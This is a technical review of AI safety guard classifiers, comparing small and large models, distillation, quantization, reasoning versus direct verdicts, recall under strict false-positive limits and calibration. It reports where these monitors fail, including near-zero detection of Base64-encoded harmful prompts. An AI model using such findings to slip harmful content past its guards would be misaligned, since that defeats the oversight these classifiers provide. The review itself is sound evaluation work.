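The small model trails by 1.9 points on English responses, but the gap in the RTP-LX average is five times as large. The English prompts in RTP-LX also show a 1.9-point gap, so the extra loss comes from the other languages. The small model trails by 12.7 points in Arabic and by 11.7 in the 30 languages that Qwen groups as "others", many of which have little guard training data. Strict mapping gives the better score in every language and at every size, so none of this gap comes from switching mappings. A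 team that looked only at English results would therefore underestimate how much performance it would lose by using the small model to save most of the compute.

The amount of guard training data in each language only partly explains the pattern. Korean has the third-largest share, 9.9%, about twice that of Japanese, but the small model loses 9.1 points in Korean and 4.2 in Japanese. The 0.6B base model's ability in each language before Qwen trained it as a guard probably matters too.

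On PolyGuard-Response, the gap is 3.2 points in English and 4.0 in the eight languages grouped as "others", so the gap outside English is not always ten points. Neither average predicts how the small model will do in Arabic, so a team that serves Arabic speakers would have to test it on the kind of Arabic text the team expects.

### The same recipe on larger models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, tested one training method over a much wider range of model sizes. Their guard checks reasoning traces, the intermediate thinking that some models write out before they answer. It writes an analysis of each trace, then labels the trace safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The team trained it on 7,000 pairs of requests and traces in two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on examples to which three models gave the same label. The second used the examples those models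 labelled differently to train the guard to prefer a correct analysis to an incorrect one.

"Potentially harmful" traces hint at a harmful method but lack the details needed to carry it out. The team counted them as unsafe when it calculated F1, but also reported how often the guard gave them the right label. It applied the recipe to six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model:

| Qwen2.5 size | F1 | Accuracy on "potentially harmful" | Seconds per trace | GPU memory |
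|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 80.1 | 65.4% | 9.3 | 0.9 GB |
| 1.5B | 84.8 | not reported | 10.3 | 2.9 GB |
| 3B | 87.3 | 76.8% | 13.0 | 5.8 GB |
| 7B | 88.5 | 81.2% | 14.0 | 14.2 GB |
| 32B | 89.5 | 83.7% | 22.6 | 61.0 GB |
| 72B | 90.1 | not reported | 30.3 | 135.4 GB |

F1 rises with each increase in model size, but most of the gain comes by 3 billion parameters. Going from 0.5 to 3 billion adds 7.2 points, and going on to 72 billion adds another 2.8 but takes about 24 times the memory. Accuracy on borderline traces improves more at larger sizes. Between 3 and 32 billion parameters, it rises by 6.9 points on "potentially harmful" traces, while overall F1 rises by 2.2. A company that cares mostly about blatant harm would gain little from the larger model, but one that treats borderline material differently would gain more than the rise in F1.

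The gains from larger models also level off in *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025). *GuardReasoner* trains Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 127,000 examples with written reasoning. On five English response sets, the models' average scores, weighted by the number of items, are 79.1, 80.8 and 81.2. On prompts, they score 77.7, 80.8 and 81.1.

One experiment in *GuardReasoner* compares the effects of model size and training data. After the first training stage, an 8B model trained on 100,358 examples scored 77.8 on prompts, while a 1B model trained on all 127,544 scored 78.6. The counts show that the smaller set left out the examples from BeaverTails, so adding this one dataset raised the 1B model's score more than increasing its size to 8B without the data would have. The 8B model also improved with the added data, reaching 80.4.

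Training on the right kind of text can matter more than model size. Li and colleagues tested the three GuardReasoner models on reasoning traces, a kind of text the models had not been trained on, and measured average F1 scores of 78.7, 80.0 and 80.6, from smallest to largest. Their own 1B guard, built on the same base model as the smallest GuardReasoner but trained on traces, scored 87.5. Changing the training data and recipe therefore raised F1 by almost nine points, compared with about two for an eightfold increase in parameters.

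Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, found almost no effect of size. They started from the three Qwen3Guard-Gen models and rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including conversations and logs of AI agents using tools. They replaced the written verdict with a classification head and trained it to treat different versions of the same case alike. They then tested the guards on agent logs and on material that the guard must judge against a policy supplied with it:

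| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent logs) | 66.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a policy) | 64.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| DynaBench (interactions with a policy) | 74.9 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Before this training, the 0.6B and 4B versions of Qwen3Guard scored 56.7 and 70.4 on DynaBench. The 13.7-point gap disappeared once both were trained on the new formats. Much of the larger model's apparent advantage therefore came from handling an unfamiliar task better. None of the three tests contains ordinary chat responses, though, so the near-tie doesn't show that a 0.6B guard is as good as an 8B one in normal use. The tests are unlikely to have been too easy to separate the models, since the scores are far from 100. The training material is a more plausible limit, because all three sizes were trained on the same 1,000 cases.

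### Five families on one test set

Each of these studies used its own test, so their gaps aren't directly comparable. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five model families at two or more sizes on the same material. They sampled 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and collected reasoning traces and responses from four models, two of which had been altered to refuse less. Three large language models then labelled everything by majority vote, and people intervened only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its label. After discarding incomplete outputs, the team had 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and response.

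| Family | Sizes | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning traces | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | 85.5 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 81.5 → 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 68.7 → 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B → 9B | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 50.4 → 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B → 8B | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 |

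The larger model wins every comparison, but by very different amounts. On responses, the gap is 2.1 points for Qwen3Guard, close to the 1.9 in Qwen's own English tests, and 15.5 for PolyGuard. Both PolyGuard models started from Qwen2.5 and learned from the same 1.91 million examples, so a shared recipe doesn't guarantee a small gap. (The comparison is less clean for Llama Guard 3, whose two sizes come from different versions of Llama.)

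The ranking of the families also changes with size. PolyGuard leads Qwen3Guard by half a point on responses at 8 billion parameters, but trails it by 12.8 points among the small models. A team that picked PolyGuard based on the large model's results and then deployed the small one would have chosen the weaker guard.

The gap between a large and a small guard model on prompts is a poor predictor of their gap on responses. The two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard score almost the same on prompts, but the smaller one scores 4.5 points lower on responses and 7.7 points lower on reasoning traces. For Llama Guard 3, the gap is larger on prompts, at almost 25 points compared with 15 on responses.

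About 45% of the responses are harmful, so a guard that flagged every one would have an F1 of about 62. Llama Guard 3-1B and both ShieldGemma models score below that baseline. The larger Llama Guard scores 15 points higher than the 1B model, which puts it four points above the baseline. PolyGuard's rise from 69 to 84 is also 15 points, but it starts above the baseline, so the two gains are not equivalent.

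In TRACE's results, Qwen3Guard's smallest and largest models are three points apart on prompts overall. But on prompts that write the request in a code such as Base64, the smallest model scores 2.4 and the largest 43.5. The order reverses on the responses to those prompts, where the smallest scores 18.2 and the largest 5.7. All four scores are too low to rely on, but they show that the models' similar averages don't come from similar behaviour on every kind of text.

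### Where the larger model is no better

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 27B version of Google's ShieldGemma scores higher than the 9B version on every average except the one for English prompts, the best-known set of benchmarks. On English prompts, the 27B version averages 70.0 and the 9B version 70.4. The larger model leads by 3.7 points on English responses, 4.0 on Chinese responses and 6.0 on RTP-LX.

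In one *GuardReasoner* baseline, the largest model is clearly the worst. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the three Llama models on the original labels from the same datasets, without the written reasoning. Averaged over the prompt, response and refusal-detection tasks, the 1B, 3B and 8B models scored 72.3, 72.7 and 67.5. (The paper prints 74.7 for the 1B model, but its three task scores average 72.3.) With the full recipe, the models scored 82.0, 82.6 and 84.0, improving with size as expected.

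The baseline's individual scores suggest unstable training more than a general disadvantage of size. The 8B model had the best response score of the three, 79.8, but scored only 56.6 on refusals. The 3B model scored 66.8 on responses, 11 points below the 1B model, yet had the best score on prompts. A team that trained a single guard at each size with this recipe could have drawn very different conclusions about size from different tasks.

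GLiGuard, a 0.3-billion-parameter guard from Zaratiana and colleagues, scores close to much larger guards from other families. It averages 82.7 on four response sets, 1.4 points below Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and slightly above WildGuard-7B. GLiGuard is an encoder, which reads text in both directions at once and doesn't generate any. Its training data is the same public set used for WildGuard, with extra labels from GPT-4.1.

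Its average depends heavily on one exceptional score, on SafeRLHF. The individual scores in Zaratiana and colleagues allow a comparison without that set:

| Responses | GLiGuard (0.3B) | WildGuard-7B | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.0 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
| BeaverTails | 81.1 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 74.3 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| Average of all four | 82.7 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
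| Average without SafeRLHF | 82.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 |

Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard is more than six points behind both larger models. The gap is largest on XSTest, where most responses are safe, so false alarms probably account for much of it. GLiGuard is still very good for its size, and on one graphics processor it handles a short text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. But its average across all four sets makes it look like a much closer substitute for the large guards than it is on three of them.

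Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that data quality, training strategy and specialization matter more than scale alone. This fits their results, since the 27B ShieldGemma has the lowest averages in their table. But the guards they compare differ in all four factors at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate each one's effect.

### What makes the gap large or small

The studies' findings are more consistent than their headline results suggest. Size helps most in cases that the guard's training covered poorly, such as Arabic prompts for Qwen3Guard or custom policies before the fine-tuning in *UNIGUARD*, because a larger base model has more general knowledge to apply. When the training includes plenty of similar examples, a small model can learn most of what the test requires.

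However, more training data doesn't always favour the small model. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard both build on Qwen3, but YuFeng-XGuard used 2.80 million examples to Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million. On TRACE responses, their 0.6B versions are level, but at 8B YuFeng-XGuard leads by 2.5 points. Perhaps only the larger model could use the extra data. Wu and colleagues warn that the two teams' data and training methods also differed, so this is a guess.

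How well a guard model's policy matches a benchmark limits how much a larger size can help. ShieldGemma covers four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Many benchmarks also count fraud, privacy violations or other harms, which a larger model with the same four categories isn't meant to flag. On the HarmBench prompts, ShieldGemma's F1 falls from 60.6 at 9 billion parameters to 57.3 at 27 billion, which means the smaller model catches about 43% of the prompts and the larger one about 40%.

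Default thresholds can create or hide a gap between model sizes, and ShieldGemma-2B's results suggest the effect might be large. In *GuardReasoner*, the model scores 5.8 on SimpleSafetyTests, which means it flagged 3 of 100 harmful prompts, while the 9B version flagged 85. In TRACE, both models flag far too much safe text. The 9B model's measured advantage on responses is 28 points in *GuardReasoner* and 7.5 in TRACE. The test items differ, but a guard that flags almost nothing in one evaluation and too much in another was probably run with a different prompt or cut-off. A comparison at default settings can't show whether the smaller model is worse at recognizing harm or just has a badly placed threshold.

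Some tests are also too easy to reveal much difference. On SimpleSafetyTests, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard catches 98 of 100 prompts under strict mapping and the 8B model catches 99. On the HarmBench prompts, the 0.6B model catches 233 of 239 and the 8B model catches all of them. Including both sets in the English prompt average narrows the gap between the two models.

Wrong labels limit scores on other benchmarks, because a better model gets no credit for being right where the label is wrong. After people corrected labels in the prompt benchmarks, the gap between the 1B and 8B GuardReasoner models grew from 3.4 to 6.1 points. This increase probably overstates the effect of wrong labels, because the reviewers started from GuardReasoner's own errors and could read its explanations. The passage describing the review is about the 8B model, which may have gained the most from the corrections.

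### How developers make small guards

The simplest way to get a small guard is to fine-tune a small base model, as Qwen did. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher can label far more text than people could, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and its standard for what counts as harmful. The student therefore also needs to be tested on labels from another source, because agreement with the teacher is not enough to show that it classifies text correctly.

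da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, designed such a test. They wanted a guard that runs on an ordinary processor, where models with billions of parameters take seconds per request. They ran several candidate teachers on a benchmark and chose Llama Guard 3-8B, which had the highest F1 averaged over harm categories. It labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in seven categories. For datasets that consist entirely of harmful requests, the team overrode any "safe" label. It then trained students of several kinds, from simple word-based classifiers to small generative models.

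The test set has 6,361 prompts, labelled independently of the teacher, and the team removed any training prompts that also appeared in it. The public benchmarks it draws on contain only harmful prompts, so the team added 600 harmless ones, many of which superficially resemble violations. A guard that flagged everything would still be right about 91% of the time, so overall accuracy would reward a student for flagging too much. Results on the separate harmless set reveal this over-flagging.

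The students matched the large guards within statistical uncertainty on adversarial prompts, but the large guards did better on a cleaner reference set. The smallest generative student flagged about 23 of the 600 harmless prompts (3.8%), and its teacher flagged about 29 (4.8%). A difference of six prompts is too small to show that the student is really better, but there is no sign that it achieved its recall by raising more false alarms. The fastest useful model was an encoder, which needs about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. In experiments that varied parts of the recipe, rebalancing the training data so that rare categories counted for more was the only choice that proved decisive.

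These tests cover prompts only. *Reasoning Shield* gives a better idea of how a distilled guard copes with longer model output, because most of its training labels came from three general-purpose models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Li and colleagues gave these teachers the same detailed instructions as the finished guards and tested everyone on traces that people had labelled:

| Model | F1, traces from models used in training | F1, traces from other models |
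|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-1B (student) | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| ReasoningShield-3B (student) | 91.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (best teacher) | 89.0 | 82.5 |

Both students beat their best teacher on traces from the four open models that had supplied the training examples. On traces from commercial models they had never seen, the 3B student scored 1.1 points below that teacher and the 1B student 4.8 points below. The 1B student did almost as well as the 3B student on the familiar models, so a test using only those models would have missed most of the difference between them.

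A teacher model can also clean existing labels rather than supply new ones, as Qwen3-32B did for Qwen3Guard. In Qwen's tests, this step raised the 4B guard's average on English responses by 0.5 points under strict mapping and 0.8 under loose mapping. Moving from the 4B to the 8B guard adds nothing under strict mapping and about 0.6 points under loose mapping. For this model family and these tests, cleaning the labels helped at least as much as doubling the number of parameters.

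Pruning and quantization instead shrink a model that already exists. Pruning removes parts of the network, such as whole layers, and usually requires more training afterwards to restore performance. Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which Meta researchers described in 2024, is quantized to four-bit integers (INT4). A billion parameters take up about 2 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but only about 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which makes a guard much easier to run on a phone.

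To measure the effect of quantization, a developer has to run the same test on the same model at both precisions. If the model was pruned or distilled first, the comparison should also include the model from before that step. A four-bit guard might match the 16-bit 1B version and still be far worse than the 8B model whose results led a team to choose the family. On TRACE responses, the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 differ by 15 points before any quantization. F1 can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, since a compressed guard may miss some items the original caught and catch others it missed. Counting the changed verdicts separately for harmful and safe items would reveal this.

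## Does it matter whether the model writes a verdict, reasons first or returns a score?

How a guard gives its verdict has little effect on F1, but a large effect on the share of harmful requests it catches once a team limits false alarms. If each guard may flag only one safe request in twenty, two guards with nearly the same F1 can differ by more than 30 percentage points in that share. All the guards compared here read the complete item, so missing text doesn't explain these differences.

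### Four ways to get a verdict

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door and the assistant explains how to pick the lock. A guard that writes its label reads the exchange, computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and writes the token with the highest logit. If "Unsafe" has a logit of 2.0 and "Safe" has 1.0, it writes "Unsafe". The guard's users see only that word, not the logits.

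A reasoning guard writes an analysis before the label, perhaps of whether the steps are usable and whether the user owns the door. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the label depends on the analysis as well as the exchange. Writing the analysis takes more computation. The 8B GuardReasoner model of Liu and colleagues writes about 260 tokens per item and takes 36 milliseconds, compared with 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds for a version trained only on labels.

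A team with access to the logits can also turn them into a score. Writing z for a logit, the normalized probability of the unsafe label is

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

In the example, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The formula ignores any probability the model gives to other words. The guard doesn't have to write anything, because the team can supply the start of the answer, up to the label, and read the logits for the next token. For Qwen3Guard, Ovalle and colleagues computed a strict score, which adds the probabilities of "controversial" and "unsafe", and a loose score, which uses "unsafe" alone.

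With two labels, writing the more probable one is the same as flagging every item with a score of at least 0.5. A written label therefore fixes one operating point, a single pair of recall and false-positive rate. A team that finds the guard too strict can't raise the threshold, because the model writes "Unsafe" whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99. Qwen3Guard's third label gives users a choice of only two operating points.

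A classification head computes its score from the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The label-token score, σ(z(unsafe) − z(safe)), has the same form in most language models, because each logit is a weighted sum of the final hidden state's values. The two methods differ mainly in training. A language model learns its label weights as part of learning to generate text, while developers train a head specifically to score harm and can give it one output per category. Iris's heads take the hidden state at the message's last token as input. Their training set had 60,361 records with yes-or-no labels and 106,978 with probabilities from a larger teacher model.

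### What reasoning does under a strict limit

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared nine models with and without written reasoning on nine of the usual safety test sets, four of prompts and five of responses. They asked five ordinary Llama and Qwen models either to reason first or to answer directly. Three others were reasoning models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and the researchers switched off their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. The ninth was a Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data. In both modes they took the score from the label tokens. They measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and recall at the threshold where at most 1% of safe items were flagged.

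The averages below weight each test set by its size:

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on / off | AUROC, on / off | Recall at 1% false positives, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.806 / 0.804 | 0.858 / 0.872 | 0.081 / 0.317 |
| K2-Think | 0.824 / 0.817 | 0.881 / 0.889 | 0.161 / 0.398 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 0.802 / 0.819 | 0.880 / 0.894 | 0.223 / 0.399 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.818 / 0.805 | 0.882 / 0.879 | 0.241 / 0.361 |
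| Llama-3-8B | 0.777 / 0.800 | 0.852 / 0.882 | 0.295 / 0.318 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.806 / 0.769 | 0.855 / 0.884 | 0.138 / 0.400 |

For QwQ-32B, reasoning changes accuracy by 0.2 points but cuts recall at the strict limit to about a quarter. All nine models had lower average recall at 1% false positives when they reasoned, but seven had higher accuracy, so reporting only accuracy would make reasoning look better for most of them.

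Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities. The model gave one harmless ToxicChat message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. The average probability over many false alarms also climbed towards certainty. By the time the model reaches the label, the analysis it has written already supports one answer, so the score no longer reflects how doubtful the item was at the start.

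The problem is that false alarms end up among the correct detections at the top of the ranking. High scores alone would do no harm, since a threshold of 0.9999 works as well as one of 0.7. XSTest provides a small example, with 368 safe responses, so a 1% limit allows three false alarms. Under that limit, QwQ-32B with reasoning catches 20 of the 78 harmful responses, so at least four safe responses scored at least as high as the other 58 harmful ones. Without reasoning, it catches 71. With a 3% limit, which allows 11 false alarms, the reasoning version catches 72.

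A result that depends on so few items is fragile. With a different prompt that also asked for a confidence figure, QwQ-32B with reasoning caught 57 of the 78 at the 1% limit. Its average recall over all nine sets was still lower with reasoning (16.8%) than without (30.6%), but the gap shrank from 24 points to 14. Wrong labels could also distort the comparison. The *CourtGuard* audit found many harmful items among those that BeaverTails labels safe, and a guard that correctly flags a dozen of them with high confidence would use up its whole 1% false-positive allowance on that set. This affects both modes, but it penalizes the more confident one more.

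As with QwQ-32B, reasoning lowers the fine-tuned Llama's recall, in this case from 40.0% to 13.8%. The two models' results seem to differ on accuracy, where the Llama gains 3.7 points with reasoning, but at least part of that gain comes from the threshold. On OpenAI Moderation, the Llama's accuracy is 81.4% with reasoning and only 66.6% without, yet its AUROC is higher without (0.950 against 0.921). At the threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts, the version without reasoning catches 74.9% of harmful ones. Since 31% of the prompts are harmful, its accuracy at that threshold would be about 89%. Its accuracy was low because the threshold of 0.5 was poorly placed, even though its scores separated safe and harmful prompts well.

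Fine-tuning also widened the gap. Reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B's recall at the 1% limit by 2.3 points before fine-tuning and by 26.2 points afterwards. The loss therefore depends on how a model learned to reason as well as on the reasoning itself.

Chegini and colleagues raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% by telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, though answering directly still did better overall. They also tried averaging the scores from both modes. For the five ordinary models, this came within about three points of the better mode's recall at the 1% limit and sometimes beat it, but it requires running the guard twice.

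Reasoning can also help under a strict limit if it prevents false alarms. The team ran the same comparison on hallucination detection, where the model checks an answer against a source document. On CovidQA, one of the datasets, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold. Its recall at the 1% limit was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning.

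### Equal F1, unequal recall: the Iris comparison

Ovalle and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. They compared Iris, which uses 3.2 billion of its 28.7 billion parameters for each token, with seven other open models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses. For each model, they recorded F1 at the default decision, then chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. They took the other models' scores from their label tokens.

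| Model | Reasons first | Request F1 | Harmful requests caught at 5% | Response F1 | Harmful responses caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | No | 88.8 | 78.6% | 89.0 | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | No | 78.4 | 43.2% | 73.9 | 66.3% |
| Shieldstral (3B) | No | 73.5 | 40.4% | 71.0 | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Yes | 76.5 | 66.1% | 67.9 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 88.5 | 46.6% | 80.3 | 31.0% |
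| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 87.7 | 51.2% | 81.3 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 86.1 | 66.1% | 78.6 | 39.5% |

DeepSeek nearly ties Iris on request F1 but catches 32 percentage points fewer of the harmful requests when false alarms are limited to 5% of safe requests. By default, DeepSeek flags 148 of the 1,716 safe requests and catches 1,291 of the 1,479 harmful ones. To meet the limit, it must drop at least 63 false alarms, and it loses 602 correct detections in the process. Iris starts with more false alarms, 199, but loses only about 180 correct detections to meet the limit. DeepSeek's default already meets a 10% limit, where it catches 87.3% of harmful requests and Iris catches 88.6%.

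A reasoning guard can do well under a strict limit on false positives as long as its written verdicts already meet that limit. OpenAI's reasoning guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, flags 4.8% of safe requests by default, so a 5% limit doesn't reduce its recall on requests. But it flags 10.1% of safe responses, and meeting the limit there cuts its recall from about 68% to 35%.

The guards that write a label without reasoning lose much less at the 5% limit. By default, Qwen3Guard under strict mapping flags 6.4% of safe responses and catches about 71% of harmful ones. At the 5% limit, it still catches 66%. It does this without a classification head, so a generative guard can supply a usable score if its users read the label probabilities. On responses, Qwen3Guard and the small Shieldstral both catch more at the 5% limit than any of the reasoning models, although the three general-purpose reasoning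 models all have a higher F1. On requests, the reasoning models remain ahead of both guards.

Iris's own lead deserves more caution. Its makers built the test set, and three language models labelled the responses by majority vote. Iris was trained on the safety policy that the test applies, while most of the other models were given that policy in their prompt and Qwen3Guard used its own. Choosing each threshold on the test items is a smaller problem. When Ovalle and colleagues repeated the comparison with separate items for choosing and testing, no model's recall at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points. Iris's results have no bearing on the fall in DeepSeek's recall between its default and the 5% limit, but labelling errors could affect it.

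More reasoning did not always make the results worse. Ovalle and colleagues ran five models at a lower and a higher effort setting:

| Model | Average tokens written, lower → higher effort | Harmful requests caught at 5% | Harmful responses caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 334 → 627 | 55.1% → 46.6% | 38.6% → 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 554 → 766 | 70.6% → 66.1% | 57.2% → 39.5% |
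| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 → 930 | 41.2% → 51.2% | 39.6% → 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 146 → 1,758 | 40.6% → 66.1% | 26.1% → 35.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 125 → 875 | 40.3% → 62.3% | 19.8% → 31.0% |

DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 did better with less reasoning, and the other three did better with more. Ovalle and colleagues ran the low-effort and high-effort tests of the two GPT-OSS-Safeguard models on different serving builds (versions of the software that runs the model), so those results can't settle whether more reasoning helps. GLM is the clearest exception to the pattern in *Reasoning's Razor*. At low effort it writes only about 20 tokens, hardly more than a label, and the share of harmful requests it catches is about ten points lower than at maximum effort. Teams will have to test whether reasoning helps a particular guard at a particular limit.

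### What reasoning is good for

Developers of reasoning guards report large gains in F1, such as GuardReasoner's 10 to 16 points over label-only training, though much of that margin probably comes from its unstable baseline. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data and changed only whether it wrote the reasoning before the label. Average F1 across the prompt, response and refusal tasks was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A smaller encoder with classification heads reached 82.90, and Na reports that it also kept far more recall than the reasoning guard when false positives were held to a low rate.

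Na's later work, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), compared guards that also read images. On responses, a 2B guard with a head scored 77.3 and a 3B reasoning guard scored 76.6, but the reasoning guard took about 150 times as long per verdict. The reasoning guard scored higher on prompts, 78.7 to 75.9, but most of that lead came from image test sets. On text prompts alone, the gap was 0.7 points.

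Reasoning first has had mixed effects on general-purpose models without guard training. In the GuardReasoner experiments, prompting GPT-4o to reason first raised its F1 from 70.0 to 78.0 on prompts and from 69.4 to 74.5 on responses. The older GPT-4 gained less than a point on either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested a related task, detecting prompts that attack a model. Every model tested had a higher F1 without extra reasoning, though the tests allowed only a small amount of it.

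Explanations are useful even where they don't raise F1. A reviewer can check an explanation against the policy, and GuardReasoner's explanations helped people find wrong labels in the benchmarks. But a written explanation may not be the reason for the verdict. When Na generated new reasoning for the same inputs, the guard's majority verdict changed on only about 5% of them. This is weak evidence on its own, because sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict each time. Na's more direct evidence is that the guard's hidden state early in the reasoning already indicated the final verdict.

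Reasoning changes verdicts in a model with no guard training. Chegini and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others. Its overall accuracy still fell, so it must also have cleared many harmful items.

In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3-8B on BeaverTails with critiques written by larger models. Their guard writes the label first and the critique afterwards, so a user who needs only the label can stop there. It averages 74.8 F1 on four benchmarks, compared with 72.3 for the same model trained on labels alone. The gain comes from ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, while the label-only version is slightly better on BeaverTails, the dataset both were trained on. Because the label comes first, the improvement must be due to training on the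 critiques, not to reasoning before the verdict.

Reasoning guards are often the ones that accept a policy at run time, which helps a company whose rules change. Iris would need more training to cover a fifteenth category, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard only needs the new policy in its prompt. But a guard can accept a policy without reasoning. Shieldstral does, and it answers with a single token. Given the Iris policy, Shieldstral scores 3.0 F1 points lower than GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B on requests and 3.1 points higher on responses.

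### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

A team that uses scores may want to read them as probabilities, for example to send every item between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human reviewer. That works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 really are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator takes the guard's confidence in each verdict, sorts the items into M bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

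ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of items in bin m, N is the total number of items, and the sum runs over all M bins. Suppose a guard averages 98% confidence on 80 items and gets 85% of them right, and averages 65% confidence on 20 others and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 11.4%.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error for nine guards, including three versions of Llama Guard. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. The original Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts. Most verdicts from the Llama Guard models and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. None of these guards reasons before answering, so reasoning isn't the only cause of overconfidence, though it can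 make it worse.

On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard was poorly calibrated despite scoring 92.8 F1, with an expected calibration error of 34.9%. The team also found that response scores partly reflect the prompt. When they replaced the response with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

The researchers then tested simple corrections, including temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before computing the probabilities. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91, and one of 0.73 becomes 0.62. Temperature scaling lowered Llama Guard's ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. The researchers fitted T on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, so a constant fitted to a company's own traffic might do better.

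Temperature scaling can't recover the recall that a reasoning guard loses under a strict false-positive limit. It moves every score towards 0.5 but keeps the items in the same order, so a threshold that flags 1% of safe items still catches the same harmful ones.

Newer guards are still poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* finds that Qwen3Guard ranks harmful items well but has a much higher ECE than the paper's own guard and makes more errors with confidence above 90%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for semantic robustness cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%, but the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23% afterwards.

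A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a guard a good choice. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of general-purpose models as moderators, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the ranked models, 0.127, but missed more harmful items than any of the others. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, 0.368 overall. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flagged so many harmless items with high confidence.

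*Safety-Flag* also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and for every model this was better calibrated than the label probability. Chegini and colleagues found stated confidence far worse than label probability for setting a strict threshold. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall at the 1% limit was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with label probabilities, and with stated confidence its recall was zero on several datasets. Both findings can hold because a model that gives hundreds of items the same round number can be accurate about them on average, but no threshold can then separate the harmful items from the rest.

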